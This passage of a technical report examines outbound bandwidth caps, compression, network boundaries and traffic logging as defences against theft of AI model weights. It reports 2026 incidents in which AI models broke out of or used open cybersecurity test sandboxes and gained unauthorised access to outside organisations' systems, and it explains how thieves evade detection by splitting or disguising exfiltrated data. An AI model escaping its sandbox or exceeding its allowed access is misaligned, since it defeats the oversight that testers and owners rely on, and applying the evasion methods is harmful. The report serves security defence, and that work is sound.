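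Spreading customers over more data centres allows a lower outbound cap at each, but the lower caps only help against a thief who hasn't got into all of them.

### Keeping prompts, reasoning and drafts inside

The easiest way to reduce outbound data is to send only what people outside need. Customers already have their prompts, so the service doesn't have to send them back. It can also withhold the long notes that reasoning models write before answering, which most users never see. Some services generate several drafts and return only the best. With ten drafts of equal length, nine-tenths of the text can stay inside.

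Greenblatt recommends storing the rejected drafts and having another AI check them, since they might contain signs of misbehavior. The facility also has to label stored text so that later requests can refer to it. This is easy for a chat service but harder for an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) working on a customer's computer, because every command and line of code it writes there has to cross the boundary.

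### Compressing answers with a weaker model

The rest of the text can be compressed because it is predictable. Greenblatt's scheme uses a strong model, which the owner wants to protect, and a weaker one whose theft would matter much less. The strong model runs only in an inner data centre whose outbound bandwidth is capped. The weaker model runs there and in an outer data centre that serves customers.

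1. The outer data centre receives a customer's question, gives it a number and passes it inward.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre encodes the answer by using the weaker model's predictions, then sends out the code and the question's number.
4. The outer data centre runs the weaker model to decode the answer and sends the full text to the customer.

The encoding method in the third step, arithmetic coding, dates from the 1970s. If the weaker model gives "the" a 50 percent chance of coming next, both data centres assign it half of the numbers between 0 and 1. If the strong model wrote "the", the encoder keeps that half and divides it among the candidates for the following word. After the last word, it sends a binary number from the remaining range. The decoder makes the same divisions and recovers the words.

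A wide range needs few digits to identify, so predictable text costs little. A token to which the weaker model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. At a probability of 50 percent that is 1 bit, at 99 percent about 0.015 bits, and at one in a thousand 10 bits. If P stands for the strong model's probabilities and Q for the weaker model's, the average cost per token is

H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy, H(P), arises because models usually pick at random among several likely words, and even a perfect predictor can't foresee the pick. KL(P‖Q) is the extra data needed because of the weaker model's errors. Training the weaker model to imitate the strong one reduces this extra data, but it also makes the copy outside the cap more worth stealing, so an owner can't push the imitation too far.

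Greenblatt also hoped to avoid sending most of the first portion of the outbound data. The outer data centre would send in a seed with the question. A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers, so both sides would know those numbers in advance. He was not certain how the exact code would work. He also suggested training the strong model to write shorter and more predictable answers.

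When each token takes so few bits, packet headers can take up more bandwidth than the text. Users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the text has to go out a few tokens at a time. Ten tokens at 0.1 bits each come to one bit, but the standard internet headers on a packet take at least 320 bits. Greenblatt would combine ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message, with a short identifier for the whole batch. That message would still carry only 128 bits of text, so he assumed a purpose-built network protocol with much smaller headers.

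Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the proposal, using Pythia, a family of open research models, and Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. He trained a larger Pythia model on the Alpaca answers, then trained a smaller one on text that the larger one had written. Using the smaller model's predictions, new answers from the larger model could be encoded in less than 1 bit per token. For the same gap in size, larger pairs of models needed fewer bits. But Greenblatt thought that 0.1 bits per token could not be reached without further measures. The larger model always chose its most likely next token, so the experiment did not include the extra bits needed to encode random choices.

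### Compression of real conversations

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested the idea on a larger scale in 2026. The team sorted real conversations between people and chatbots by topic and encoded them with Mistral-7B, a small open model. This reduced the text to 18 percent of its size as plain token numbers. The team then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, for each of ten topics. Using the adapter that matched a conversation's topic reduced the size to 9 percent.

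In practice the facility has to choose an adapter before it knows the answer. A program that chose from the prompt alone picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time but still reached 10 percent, because even the wrong adapters helped. That is about 1.5 bits per token on average, ranging from 0.8 for role-play to 1.7 for creative writing. A second collection of conversations gave similar results.

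This method gives the customer text identical to the original, but it needs fifteen times as many bits as Greenblatt's figure of 0.1. A weaker model trained to imitate the particular strong model, as Roger's was, might close some of the gap.

The main practical difficulty is that both data centres must compute exactly the same probabilities. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny mismatch can garble the rest of the answer. Using identical hardware and software can prevent this. The team also tried restarting the code at intervals, so that an error would spoil only one block, but says the method needs more work to be robust.

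### Sending less than the full answer

Further savings require changing what the customer receives. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, solved mathematics and programming problems and then rewrote each solution as briefly as possible. After encoding, the rewritten solutions took up 3.9 percent of the original size, or 3.4 percent if the team kept the most compressible of ten attempts. Picking the most compressible of ten ordinary solutions gave 6.3 percent.

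Accuracy changed by no more than a few percentage points when the team selected for compressibility. But the rewriting removes explanation, which would matter more to a student than to a program that only needs the result. Nobody measured whether readers could still follow the solutions.

The "10 bits" in the title refer to a more extreme method, similar to Twenty Questions. Haiku, the smallest Claude 4.5 model, runs outside the cap and drafts an answer. It then generates ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, Opus answers them, and Haiku revises the draft. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions, so only the answers, ten bits in total, have to leave.

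The team reports that on the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved, and on the harder tests, 7 to 38 percent. But ten rounds of questions also let Haiku do more reasoning. To control for this, the team had Haiku answer its own questions, which requires no data from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Solved when Haiku answers itself | Solved when Opus answers |
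|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| GPQA (science) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. The ten bits from Opus added at most 9 percentage points, in geometry, and on two tests Haiku did slightly better without them. Opus was also given the correct answer, which it would not have in real use. Raising the number of questions to 100 helped little.

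The transcripts show that this happened because Haiku often asked Opus to confirm each step of a solution with a wrong starting point, or asked about details unrelated to its mistake. When Opus both asked and answered the questions, the share of programming problems solved rose to 52 percent. That arrangement wouldn't work behind a cap, because the questions would also have to be sent out.

For now, a customer who pays for the strong model would mostly get the weaker model's answer. The team has not tested the yes-or-no method on advice, creative writing or anything else without a checkable answer. It proposes using the method only where it works, and using a brief rewrite or the exact text elsewhere.

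The next table applies the measured rates to 4.6 trillion output tokens a day, the estimate for Google's API. The last two columns give the time normal traffic takes to match the size of the 3 TB file and of a compressed 300 GB copy. The question-and-answer row assumes answers of 600 tokens.

| Method | Data per day | Equals 3 TB after | Equals 300 GB after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token numbers | 9.2 TB | 8 hours | 47 minutes |
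| Exact text, 1.5 bits per token | 860 GB | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| Brief rewrite, 0.5 bits per original token | 290 GB | 10 days | 1 day |
| Greenblatt's hope, 0.1 bits per token | 58 GB | 52 days | 5 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 GB | 10 months | 1 month |

Only the first two rows describe something an owner could offer the general public today. The rewriting rate comes from mathematics and programming problems, and casual conversation might not shrink as much.

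### Internal research, public chat and video

A tight cap works best for a model that only the developer's own staff use, though researchers can be very heavy users. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that one person at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month. If a tenth of those tokens are output and cross the boundary at 2 bytes each, that person would use up a 30 GB annual budget in six weeks.

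People don't read that much. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day reads about 3.4 million tokens a month. A thousand such readers would need about 8 GB of text a year at 1.5 bits per token, well within the 30 GB. The rest of the output is material for other programs, such as test results and training data, and those programs can run inside.

Greenblatt proposes a middle zone between the data centre that holds the weights and the outside world. Approved researchers work there on local machines, and the owner caps both the data entering the zone from the data centre and the data leaving it for the outside. A researcher can then run a million queries and analyse the results without counting against the outer cap. A thief might still get the weights into the middle zone, but would have to run them on computers that the owner controls. The arrangement stops working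 if staff work from home through a remote screen, because the outside connection then has to carry what is effectively video.

A public chat service can't have such a low limit. Suppose the imaginary 3 TB model handles a tenth of the traffic on Google's API. Its answers take up 920 GB a day as plain token numbers and 86 GB after exact compression. If the owner sets the cap at twice the compressed amount to allow for peaks and growth, a thief who uses the entire cap needs 17 days to copy the full file and 1.7 days for a 300 GB copy. If the cap were twice the uncompressed amount, the smaller copy would take 4 hours. Compressing the answers gives the owner's staff a day or two to react instead of a few hours, but a patient thief could still finish.

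A model with a restricted release falls between these cases. Google initially offered its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, as Rijo reports. A budget of 30 GB a year allows 160 billion compressed tokens. Google's API customers receive that many in 50 minutes, but 10,000 specialists could each receive about 44,000 tokens per day within that budget. An owner could keep the tight budget during a limited release and drop it only when releasing the model to everyone.

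A useful cap isn't possible for video. At 1.2 GB per half hour, sending 100,000 customers one minute each takes 4 TB of outbound data a day, more than the 3 TB model itself. Video can't easily be made ten times smaller, the way text can, because video formats already remove most of the predictable detail. Putting video on separate servers would protect a language model that only writes the script, but not the video model, which has to run on those servers.

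A cap also does little to protect a small set of secret weights. Many companies take a public model and train an adapter for it on their own data, and the adapter may be only 10 to 200 MB. If a company's staff normally receive 0.7 GB of answers a day, a thief who can send out the same amount could take the adapter in 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

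## Drawing the boundary and enforcing the limit

A cap limits only the traffic passing through the cable or device where it is applied. Suppose a facility caps its internet line at 10 Mbit/s, but its owner has forgotten a gigabit link to a neighbouring office. A thief who finds that link can copy out the 3 TB model in less than seven hours instead of 28 days. The owner therefore has to find every route out of the facility before the value of the cap matters.

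### Mapping the boundary

Each step depends on the one before it, so the order matters:

1. List every system that holds weights.
2. List every link through which data can leave those systems.
3. Remove the links that nobody needs.
4. Send the remaining traffic through one controlled crossing.
5. Set the cap at that crossing.
6. Decide who may allow exceptions and when each exception ends.

The first list has to include much more than the servers that answer customers. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. The latest checkpoints are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends treating the places that store checkpoints as high-privilege systems. Researchers who adjust a model or study its inner workings also need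 direct access to its weights. The list also has to cover backups, compressed versions made for experiments, and the memory dumps that a crashing server writes to disk, which can contain whatever part of the model it was running.

Some copies of the weights may be in other companies' buildings. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Versions for US government users ran on Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds. Whoever compiles the inventory must find out which of these services keep their own copy of the weights and who controls the outbound links there.

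Internet lines are the obvious entries on the second list. A data centre may also have private links to the company's other sites, a backup line that carries traffic only when the main one fails, and connections that let equipment makers provide remote support. Most servers contain a small separate computer with its own network port, which lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the network that joins these ports in the most sensitive category and recommends isolating it. Small technical messages, such as the lookups that turn a web address into a numerical one, also belong on the list.

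Programs also open many connections that nobody planned as exits. An AI company's software might download updates, send performance data to a monitoring service, send test answers to another company's model for grading, and post alerts in a chat channel. One way to find these connections is to block all outbound traffic from a copy of the system and see what stops working. This misses connections that the system rarely uses, such as a backup line or the connection for a monthly billing job, so staff also have to check every router's settings and trace the cables.

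The owner can then remove many of these links by keeping a local store of software updates and running the monitoring and grading inside the boundary. The remaining traffic should share one crossing, because the rates of separate crossings add up, just as they do across separate sites, and each extra crossing gives staff another set of rules to keep correct.

With a single crossing, the service stops if the crossing breaks. An owner who keeps a spare has to give it the same cap and make sure that both can't run at once. The equipment should also "fail closed", meaning it lets nothing through when it is broken. This is awkward for a company whose customers expect an answer at any hour, and staff may be tempted to plug in an uncapped line until the repair is done.

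The cap applies to outbound traffic at the crossing, and the owner sets its value based on normal traffic. Exceptions then become the main weakness, such as when a new data centre needs a copy of the weights or a supplier needs a connection to repair a machine. For each exception, somebody should record who approved it, what may pass, how much of it, and when the permission ends. The equipment should close the opening automatically at that time, because people forget to do it by hand.

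An exemption from a different safeguard at Anthropic stayed in place for 11 months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, describes a setting that switched off the filters against biological misuse for outside contractors who rated the model's answers. Over those 11 months, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic reviewed the conversations it still had and found no sign of misuse. An exemption from an outbound cap could go unnoticed in the same way if it also removed the traffic from the log.

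### Ways of enforcing the cap

A thief who already controls the servers will try to remove the cap next. How hard that is depends on where the cap is.

| Means of enforcement | What a thief needs in order to defeat it |
|---|---|
| Software rule on the server | Administrator rights on that server |
| Firewall or router | The login of someone who manages it, or a flaw in its software |
| Cloud provider's limits | An account that may change network or storage settings, or control of the provider's own systems |
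| Link that can't run any faster | Someone in the building who replaces the part or lays a cable around it |
| One-way hardware for incoming data | Someone in the building, as above |

Common server operating systems can limit how fast a server sends data. The limit takes minutes to set up and protects against accidents, such as a program that uploads far more than its author intended. Anyone with administrator rights can remove it just as quickly, so it doesn't help against a thief who has taken over the servers.

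A firewall or router is a separate machine, so controlling the servers is not enough to change its rules. But staff normally manage it over the network from their own computers, so a thief with a network engineer's stolen login could raise the cap remotely. The owner can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each change, or by setting the device to accept changes only from a terminal in the same room.

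In a rented cloud, the cap is usually a setting in the provider's software, and the customer can't inspect the cables. Data can also leave by routes that don't look like network links. Someone with the right permissions might copy a file into another customer's storage, and the transfer would run over the provider's internal network without reaching the capped crossing. Anthropic lists two controls that address this. One blocks writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. The other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the request has valid credentials. Both are also software rules, so they fail if the thief can change them.

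A network interface that supports only 10 Mbit/s can't send faster, however its software is configured. Most modern ports support several speeds and choose one when they connect, so restricting such a port to 10 Mbit/s is only another setting that could be changed. For the limit to be physical, the chip itself must lack the faster modes.

Common network speeds go up in steps of ten, so the slowest link that meets a service's needs can be much faster than the intended cap. The public chat service in the earlier example needed a cap of about 16 Mbit/s after compressing its answers. The next common speed is 100 Mbit/s, at which the 3 TB file could be copied out in less than three days instead of 17. A slow link is also poorly suited to enforcing a volume budget. A budget of 30 GB a year works out to a constant 7.6 kbit/s, at which a researcher would wait 12 days for a 1 GB file.

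An owner who wants a rate between the common speeds, or a budget that allows bursts, needs a small dedicated device that counts bytes and applies a fixed rule. If nobody can reprogram the device over the network, a thief still needs someone in the building to change the rule. But a bug in the device's program could let a thief exceed the cap.

NIST, the American standards institute, also considers hardware that separates systems and enforces policy stronger than software doing the same job, in guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft standard. This is a design principle, not a measured failure rate, and it concerns outside attackers. An operator who wants the weights copied out can send its own technician to replace the hardware, so an inspector also needs some control over it.

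Receiving data normally uses outbound bandwidth too. Under TCP, which carries most internet traffic, the receiver sends back confirmations of what has arrived. If it sends a 40-byte confirmation for every two 1,500-byte packets, the confirmations come to about 1.3 percent of the incoming volume. A facility that takes in training data at 1 Gbit/s would then send out about 13 Mbit/s of confirmations, which exceeds a 10 Mbit/s cap.

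One-way hardware, often called a data diode, avoids this. A typical design is an optical cable with a light source only at the outer end and a sensor only at the inner end, so the inner side has nothing to transmit with. Because the receiver can't report lost packets, the sender has to include redundant data that the receiver can use to reconstruct them. With a diode for incoming data and a separate slow link for outgoing data, the owner can bring in any amount of data without raising the outbound cap.

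A diode still lets in malicious files. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all external data in a physically separate staging area and screening it before it goes further. They concede that current screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers.

### The network design in the SL5 draft

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues combines most of these measures in one design. They want it to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They aim to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029, so companies would still have to build most of the facilities.

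The outer layer is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several buildings, including offices in other cities, joined by encrypted lines. Each line has two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains one or more weight enclaves. Each enclave holds only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train the model or generate its answers. An enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, or only its own room or rack.

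The cap applies to data leaving the enclave for the wider network, and hardware has to enforce it. A thief who took over a system in the enclave would have to get the weights through the slow link and then across the air gap. Anything too large for the link leaves the enclave on encrypted physical media.

This is much stricter than ordinary practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an article from the law firm Wiley about draft NIST guidance, quotes NIST as saying that data centres "sometimes" need physical air-gapping. In that passage, air-gapping is meant to protect training data and comply with the law, not to stop weights from being copied out.

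An air-gapped network can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models do much of its AI research and are worth more to it for internal use than as a product. They would place no publicly accessible system on the network.

The draft's cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This is true for a thousand researchers reading their model's answers, who would need about 8 GB a year after compression, by the earlier estimate. The 3 TB weight file is 375 times larger than that, and even a 300 GB compressed copy is 37 times larger.

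It is less certain for automated research, the case that the draft puts first. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs therefore run in the wider network, and their code has to cross the capped link. The draft also advises owners to save bandwidth by moving data-heavy systems into the enclave. This conflicts with the restriction on software, because every system moved inside adds code that needs testing and might have flaws.

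Under a cap of 1 Mbit/s, a full 3 TB copy would take about 278 days to leave, and a 300 GB copy about 28 days. The link could carry about 5.4 billion uncompressed tokens a day. On the earlier assumptions, OpenAI's heaviest user would produce about 330 million output tokens a day, so the link could serve about 16 such users. That might be enough for a small research group but not for thousands of busy AI agents.

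Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic. The enclave can combine results before sending them, or send only a general plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside to write the code. How well the second approach works depends on how good the weaker model is. The draft doesn't yet set bandwidth thresholds, which will depend on model size and threat.

### Training across several sites

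Companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, and a limit on outbound bandwidth makes this hard. During training, each site computes small adjustments to the weights, called gradients, and the sites have to combine them. A full set of gradients can be about as large as the model.

Suppose two sites exchange a 3 TB set of gradients once a day. Over a network, this would take a steady 278 Mbit/s. Any cap that allowed this would also allow a full copy of the weights, which is the same size, to be sent every day, so the sites would have to compress the gradients heavily or use another route.

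In an example they call speculative, Thiergart and colleagues describe couriers carrying the gradients between sites on encrypted media once a day. This might suit some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, because the sites can work separately for longer. Ordinary training combines gradients far more often. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible under the draft's rules.

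The alternative is a fast encrypted line between the enclaves. One of the draft's three main requests for help concerns whether such a line can be safe from the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can, the enclaves on both ends would in effect form one larger enclave, and the owner would need to cap the combined bandwidth of its outward links.

### What companies say they do

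Anthropic has published the most detailed statements used here. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the company's outbound bandwidth limits a "more unique, experimental control", while many of its other measures follow established practice. The company reported that setting the limits had already helped it detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to learn how data was leaving its systems.

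Anthropic expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights out before anyone noticed, which implies that the limits of May 2025 were not yet that low. The company also said it was working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them, so it evidently had some. It described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which might eventually be necessary.

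Partners that host the models have to provide equivalent security. Anthropic names nine controls this includes, from multi-factor authentication to penetration testing, but limits on outbound bandwidth aren't among them. The list may be incomplete, but a customer or regulator would want to ask about partners' bandwidth limits, because a thief would look for the hosting site with the weakest one.

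By February 2026, Anthropic had listed bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls in an appendix on weight security. It wrote that they made stealing multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", a modest claim that almost any cap would satisfy. The appendix doesn't give a rate or any test results. It refers readers to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* for planned improvements, which sets out goals rather than results.

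*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten types of control and states that the company redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The public therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a caveat. Keeping such details from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge the controls. The company expects protection to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

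An outside review of the August report by the evaluation group METR didn't test the limits either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The change was part of a company-wide security effort that began in April and for a time included roughly 150 product engineers. Blocking by default reduces the number of open routes, and a cap limits how much data can leave by those that remain. The owner needs both controls because blocking other routes does not stop a thief who can use a permitted one.

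For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the evidence is much thinner. The SL5 draft thanks Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Vijay Bolina, who used to hold that post at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic staff, including a deputy security chief. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse it. Their help shows interest in the subject, but it doesn't show that any of these companies meets the draft's requirements.

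Anthropic has therefore shown that it has some form of limit and takes the idea seriously, but it hasn't publicly demonstrated how long a thief in control of its servers would need to copy out a model.

### Test environments that were open by mistake

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These tests normally run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where a model can attack practice targets without harming anyone. The first three disclosures involved different kinds of boundary.

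| Disclosed | Who ran or commissioned the test | What the testers intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | No way out | Models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw |
| 30 July | Anthropic, in another company's environment | No way out | A configuration mistake had left internet access open |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Internet access | The model took unauthorised actions against real targets |

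Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models got into Hugging Face's working systems after leaving OpenAI's sandbox. Constantin (2026) wrote in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI soon disclosed two further escapes on the same day as the British case.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This case matters most for outbound limits because, according to Anthropic, the models did not need to hack their way out of the environment, which was already open. The testers were so sure of the boundary that their instructions told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real.

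These were not thefts of weights. A test environment usually reaches the model through an API, while the weights stay on other machines. But the same mistake could happen at the edge of a weight enclave, where one wrong rule can open a route that everyone believes is closed. A physical cap would still limit the loss if the open route ran through the capped link.

Finding out how often the boundary had been open was also difficult. The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six of them, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

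A company that maps its boundary from what staff believe about their networks can miss a route out. Anthropic searched the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set that also had access. It came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports.

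Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox allows no connection except to the model's own API. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model look for a way out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. When Anthropic checked its own recent tests, it found more configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

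The owner of a weight enclave can test its boundary in much the same way, and the NIST guidance in the SL5 draft calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. The owner could put a weight-sized file of random data in the enclave, give testers administrator rights on the servers, and have them send out as much as they can by any network route. Under a 10 Mbit/s cap, no more than 756 GB can leave in a week. If the testers get more than that out, the cap isn't working or the map is missing a link. A smaller amount is encouraging, but the testers may have overlooked a link.

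## Logging outbound traffic and noticing a theft

A bandwidth cap slows a theft but doesn't prevent it. Under the 16 Mbit/s cap worked out earlier for a public chat service, a full 3 TB copy takes at least 17 days to send out, and a compressed 300 GB copy takes at least 1.7 days. The owner has that long to notice the theft and cut the link. Since copying leaves the original file unchanged, evidence of the theft has to come from traffic logs.

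### Four kinds of record

The estimates below are for the same chat service, which sends out 460 billion tokens a day, or 86 GB after lossless compression. At 600 tokens per answer, that is about 770 million answers a day.

| Record | What it contains | Storage per day | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counter, read every second | Total bytes sent through one port | 1.4 MB | 500 MB |
| Flow log | Sender, recipient, time and size of each transfer | 38 GB | 14 TB |
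| Full packet capture | Every outgoing byte | 97 GB | 35 TB |
| Request log, answers only | Plain text of each answer | 920 GB | 336 TB |
| Request log with prompts | Plain text of each question and answer | 9.2 TB | 3.4 PB |

Almost every network port has a byte counter, which records the total amount of data but not who received it. Older 32-bit counters start again from zero after 4.3 GB, which takes 36 minutes at 16 Mbit/s and 34 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. A program that reads one every hour can therefore miss several gigabytes without any sign of an error. Current equipment has 64-bit counters, which don't have this problem, but a restart can still reset them.

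A flow log also records the recipients. The estimate of its size assumes 50 bytes per entry and a separate connection for each answer. If a few long connections carry all the answers, the log is tiny but much less detailed.

Busy routers often log only a sample of packets, such as one in every 1,000. At that rate, the chance of missing a transfer of n packets entirely is 0.999ⁿ. A 1 MB file takes about 670 packets, so it has a 51 percent chance of being missed. Sampling works much better for estimating totals. A 300 GB copy takes about 200 million packets, and the roughly 200,000 that are sampled are enough to estimate its size to within about half a percent. A sampled log is therefore poor evidence that a particular small file stayed inside the network, but decent evidence of whether terabytes left it.

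Full packet capture records every packet, usually through a passive tap, a device that copies the signal on a cable to a recorder but can't alter it. A low bandwidth cap makes this affordable. A 16 Mbit/s link can't produce more than 63 TB of recordings a year, while a fully used gigabit line would produce 3.9 PB. Encrypted traffic stays unreadable unless the owner also keeps the keys, but keeping them turns the archive into a store of customers' conversations that somebody might want to steal.

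The request log is the only record of why data left, but software on the servers writes it, so a thief who controls those servers can omit or invent entries. The log also never covers data that leaves by another route.

Sending the 38 GB daily flow log across the capped link would use more than a fifth of the allowed bandwidth. Placing the recorder on a tap outside the link avoids this and keeps it out of reach of a thief who has taken over only the inner servers. An operator could still reach the recorder and falsify the log, which is a separate problem for an inspector.

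### Comparing the bytes with the answers

The byte counter and the request log come from different machines, so the owner can check one against the other:

unexplained data = bytes on the cable − logged answers − known overhead

For this, the request log has to include the compressed size of each answer. One day at the chat service might look like this:

| Item | GB |
|---|---|
| Bytes on the cable | 96.6 |
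| Compressed answers in the request log | 86.0 |
| Request numbers, 8 bytes per answer | 6.1 |
| Packet headers, 58 bytes per packet | 3.8 |
| Alerts and administration | 0.2 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 |

If the other figures are right, at most 0.5 GB of unlogged data left that day.

The example assumes that prompts arrive through one-way hardware. Over an ordinary connection, the servers would have to confirm receipt of 8.3 TB of prompts a day, which would add about 110 GB of outbound traffic, more than the answers. An owner could still subtract the confirmations from the outbound total, but an error of even a small percentage of that 110 GB could hide a lot of stolen data.

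Even half a gigabyte a day adds up to 300 GB in 20 months. The next table shows how long a constant unexplained share of the traffic would take to reach the size of a compressed copy of the weights. If the service did not compress its traffic, it would send about 965 GB a day over the cable.

| Unexplained share | Compressed answers (97 GB a day) | Plain answers (965 GB a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.5 years | 10 months |
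| 0.5% | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1% | 10 months | 1 month |
| 2% | 5 months | 16 days |

Compressing the answers therefore helps detection as well as allowing a lower cap. The same 1 percent error hides a tenth as much data.

Estimating the overhead from past traffic can hide a theft. If staff see that the cable usually carries 12 percent more than the logged answers and treat the difference as normal, that figure will include any theft already under way. Calculating each item of overhead from its cause is better. For instance, network ports usually count packets as well as bytes, so the owner can calculate the overhead from headers by multiplying the number of packets by the size of a header. Where an item is uncertain, the owner should subtract the lowest plausible value, because an estimate that is too high hides unlogged data.

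Random errors hide a theft less well than constant ones because they partly cancel over time. Suppose the unexplained amount varies by about 0.5 GB from day to day for harmless reasons. The total error grows only with the square root of time, reaching about 5 GB after 100 days. A thief who takes 0.5 GB every day has 50 GB by then, which stands out clearly.

One can work out how slow a thief would have to be. Let s be the typical random error per day, and suppose an alarm goes off when the running total exceeds three times its own typical error. To take an amount S without setting off the alarm, a thief has to spread the theft over roughly

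S² / (9 s²) days

With S at 300 GB and s at 0.5 GB, this comes to 40,000 days, or about 110 years. With plain answers and an error ten times larger, it comes to 400 days. The formula holds only if the owner has removed the constant errors, which is the difficult part. If the overhead estimate is 1 GB a day too high, a thief can copy out 1 GB a day indefinitely without being noticed.

A thief can also make the two records agree by logging stolen data as the model's answers. The comparison can't catch this, so the owner would have to re-run logged requests to check whether the model produced those answers.

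### Small pieces and many destinations

Encrypting stolen weights doesn't hide them from a byte count, because encryption doesn't make a file smaller. Ordinary web encryption adds about 20 bytes to each chunk of up to 16 KB, so a thief copying 300 GB of weights still sends slightly more than 300 GB. Software that searches outgoing traffic for parts of the weights file will find nothing, though, because encrypted weights look like random noise, as does every encrypted answer to a customer.

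Encryption makes the recipient harder to identify when the data passes through an intermediary. If the thief uploads the copy to a cloud storage company that the owner's staff also use, the flow log may show only a familiar address.

Many security systems raise an alarm when a single transfer is unusually large, so some intruders split up stolen data or slow its transfer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists more than twenty groups and programs that do this. The Russian hacking group APT28 has cut archives into pieces smaller than 1 MB. Other intruders lowered the bandwidth setting in Rclone, an ordinary file-copying program. The malware Helminth hid data in web address lookups, at most 23 bytes at a time.

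Sending out a 300 GB copy through lookups that carry 23 bytes each would take 13 billion lookups, which would be conspicuous. Sending it in 1 MB pieces would take only 300,000 transfers, but each would be hundreds of times larger than the chat service's average answer, which is 1.2 KB as plain text. If the service sends its answers uncompressed, a thief can blend in better by sending the copy as 250 million pieces of 1.2 KB. Spread over a month, these would add only about 1 percent to the service's 770 million answers a day, so neither their size nor their number would stand out.

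MITRE ATT&CK suggests looking for connections that repeatedly send pieces of data of the same size at regular intervals. This would miss some of the malware that ATT&CK itself lists, such as LunarWeb, which cuts stolen data into pieces of random size between 384 and 512 KB.

Splitting the data doesn't change the total, so the owner needs alarms on cumulative volume. A total for each destination would reveal a thief who sends many small pieces to one place, but not one who sends 1 GB a day to each of 30 places, if the alarm for each place is set at 2 GB a day. Only a total for the whole site would show the extra 30 GB a day, which is enough to complete the compressed copy in ten days.

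Resetting the totals every month creates another gap. If the alarm goes off at 20 GB of unexplained data per month, a thief can take slightly less each month and copy all the weights in about 15 months. At least one total therefore has to run from the day the weights first existed. If several sites hold the weights, someone also has to add up their totals.

### Three thefts and how they came to light

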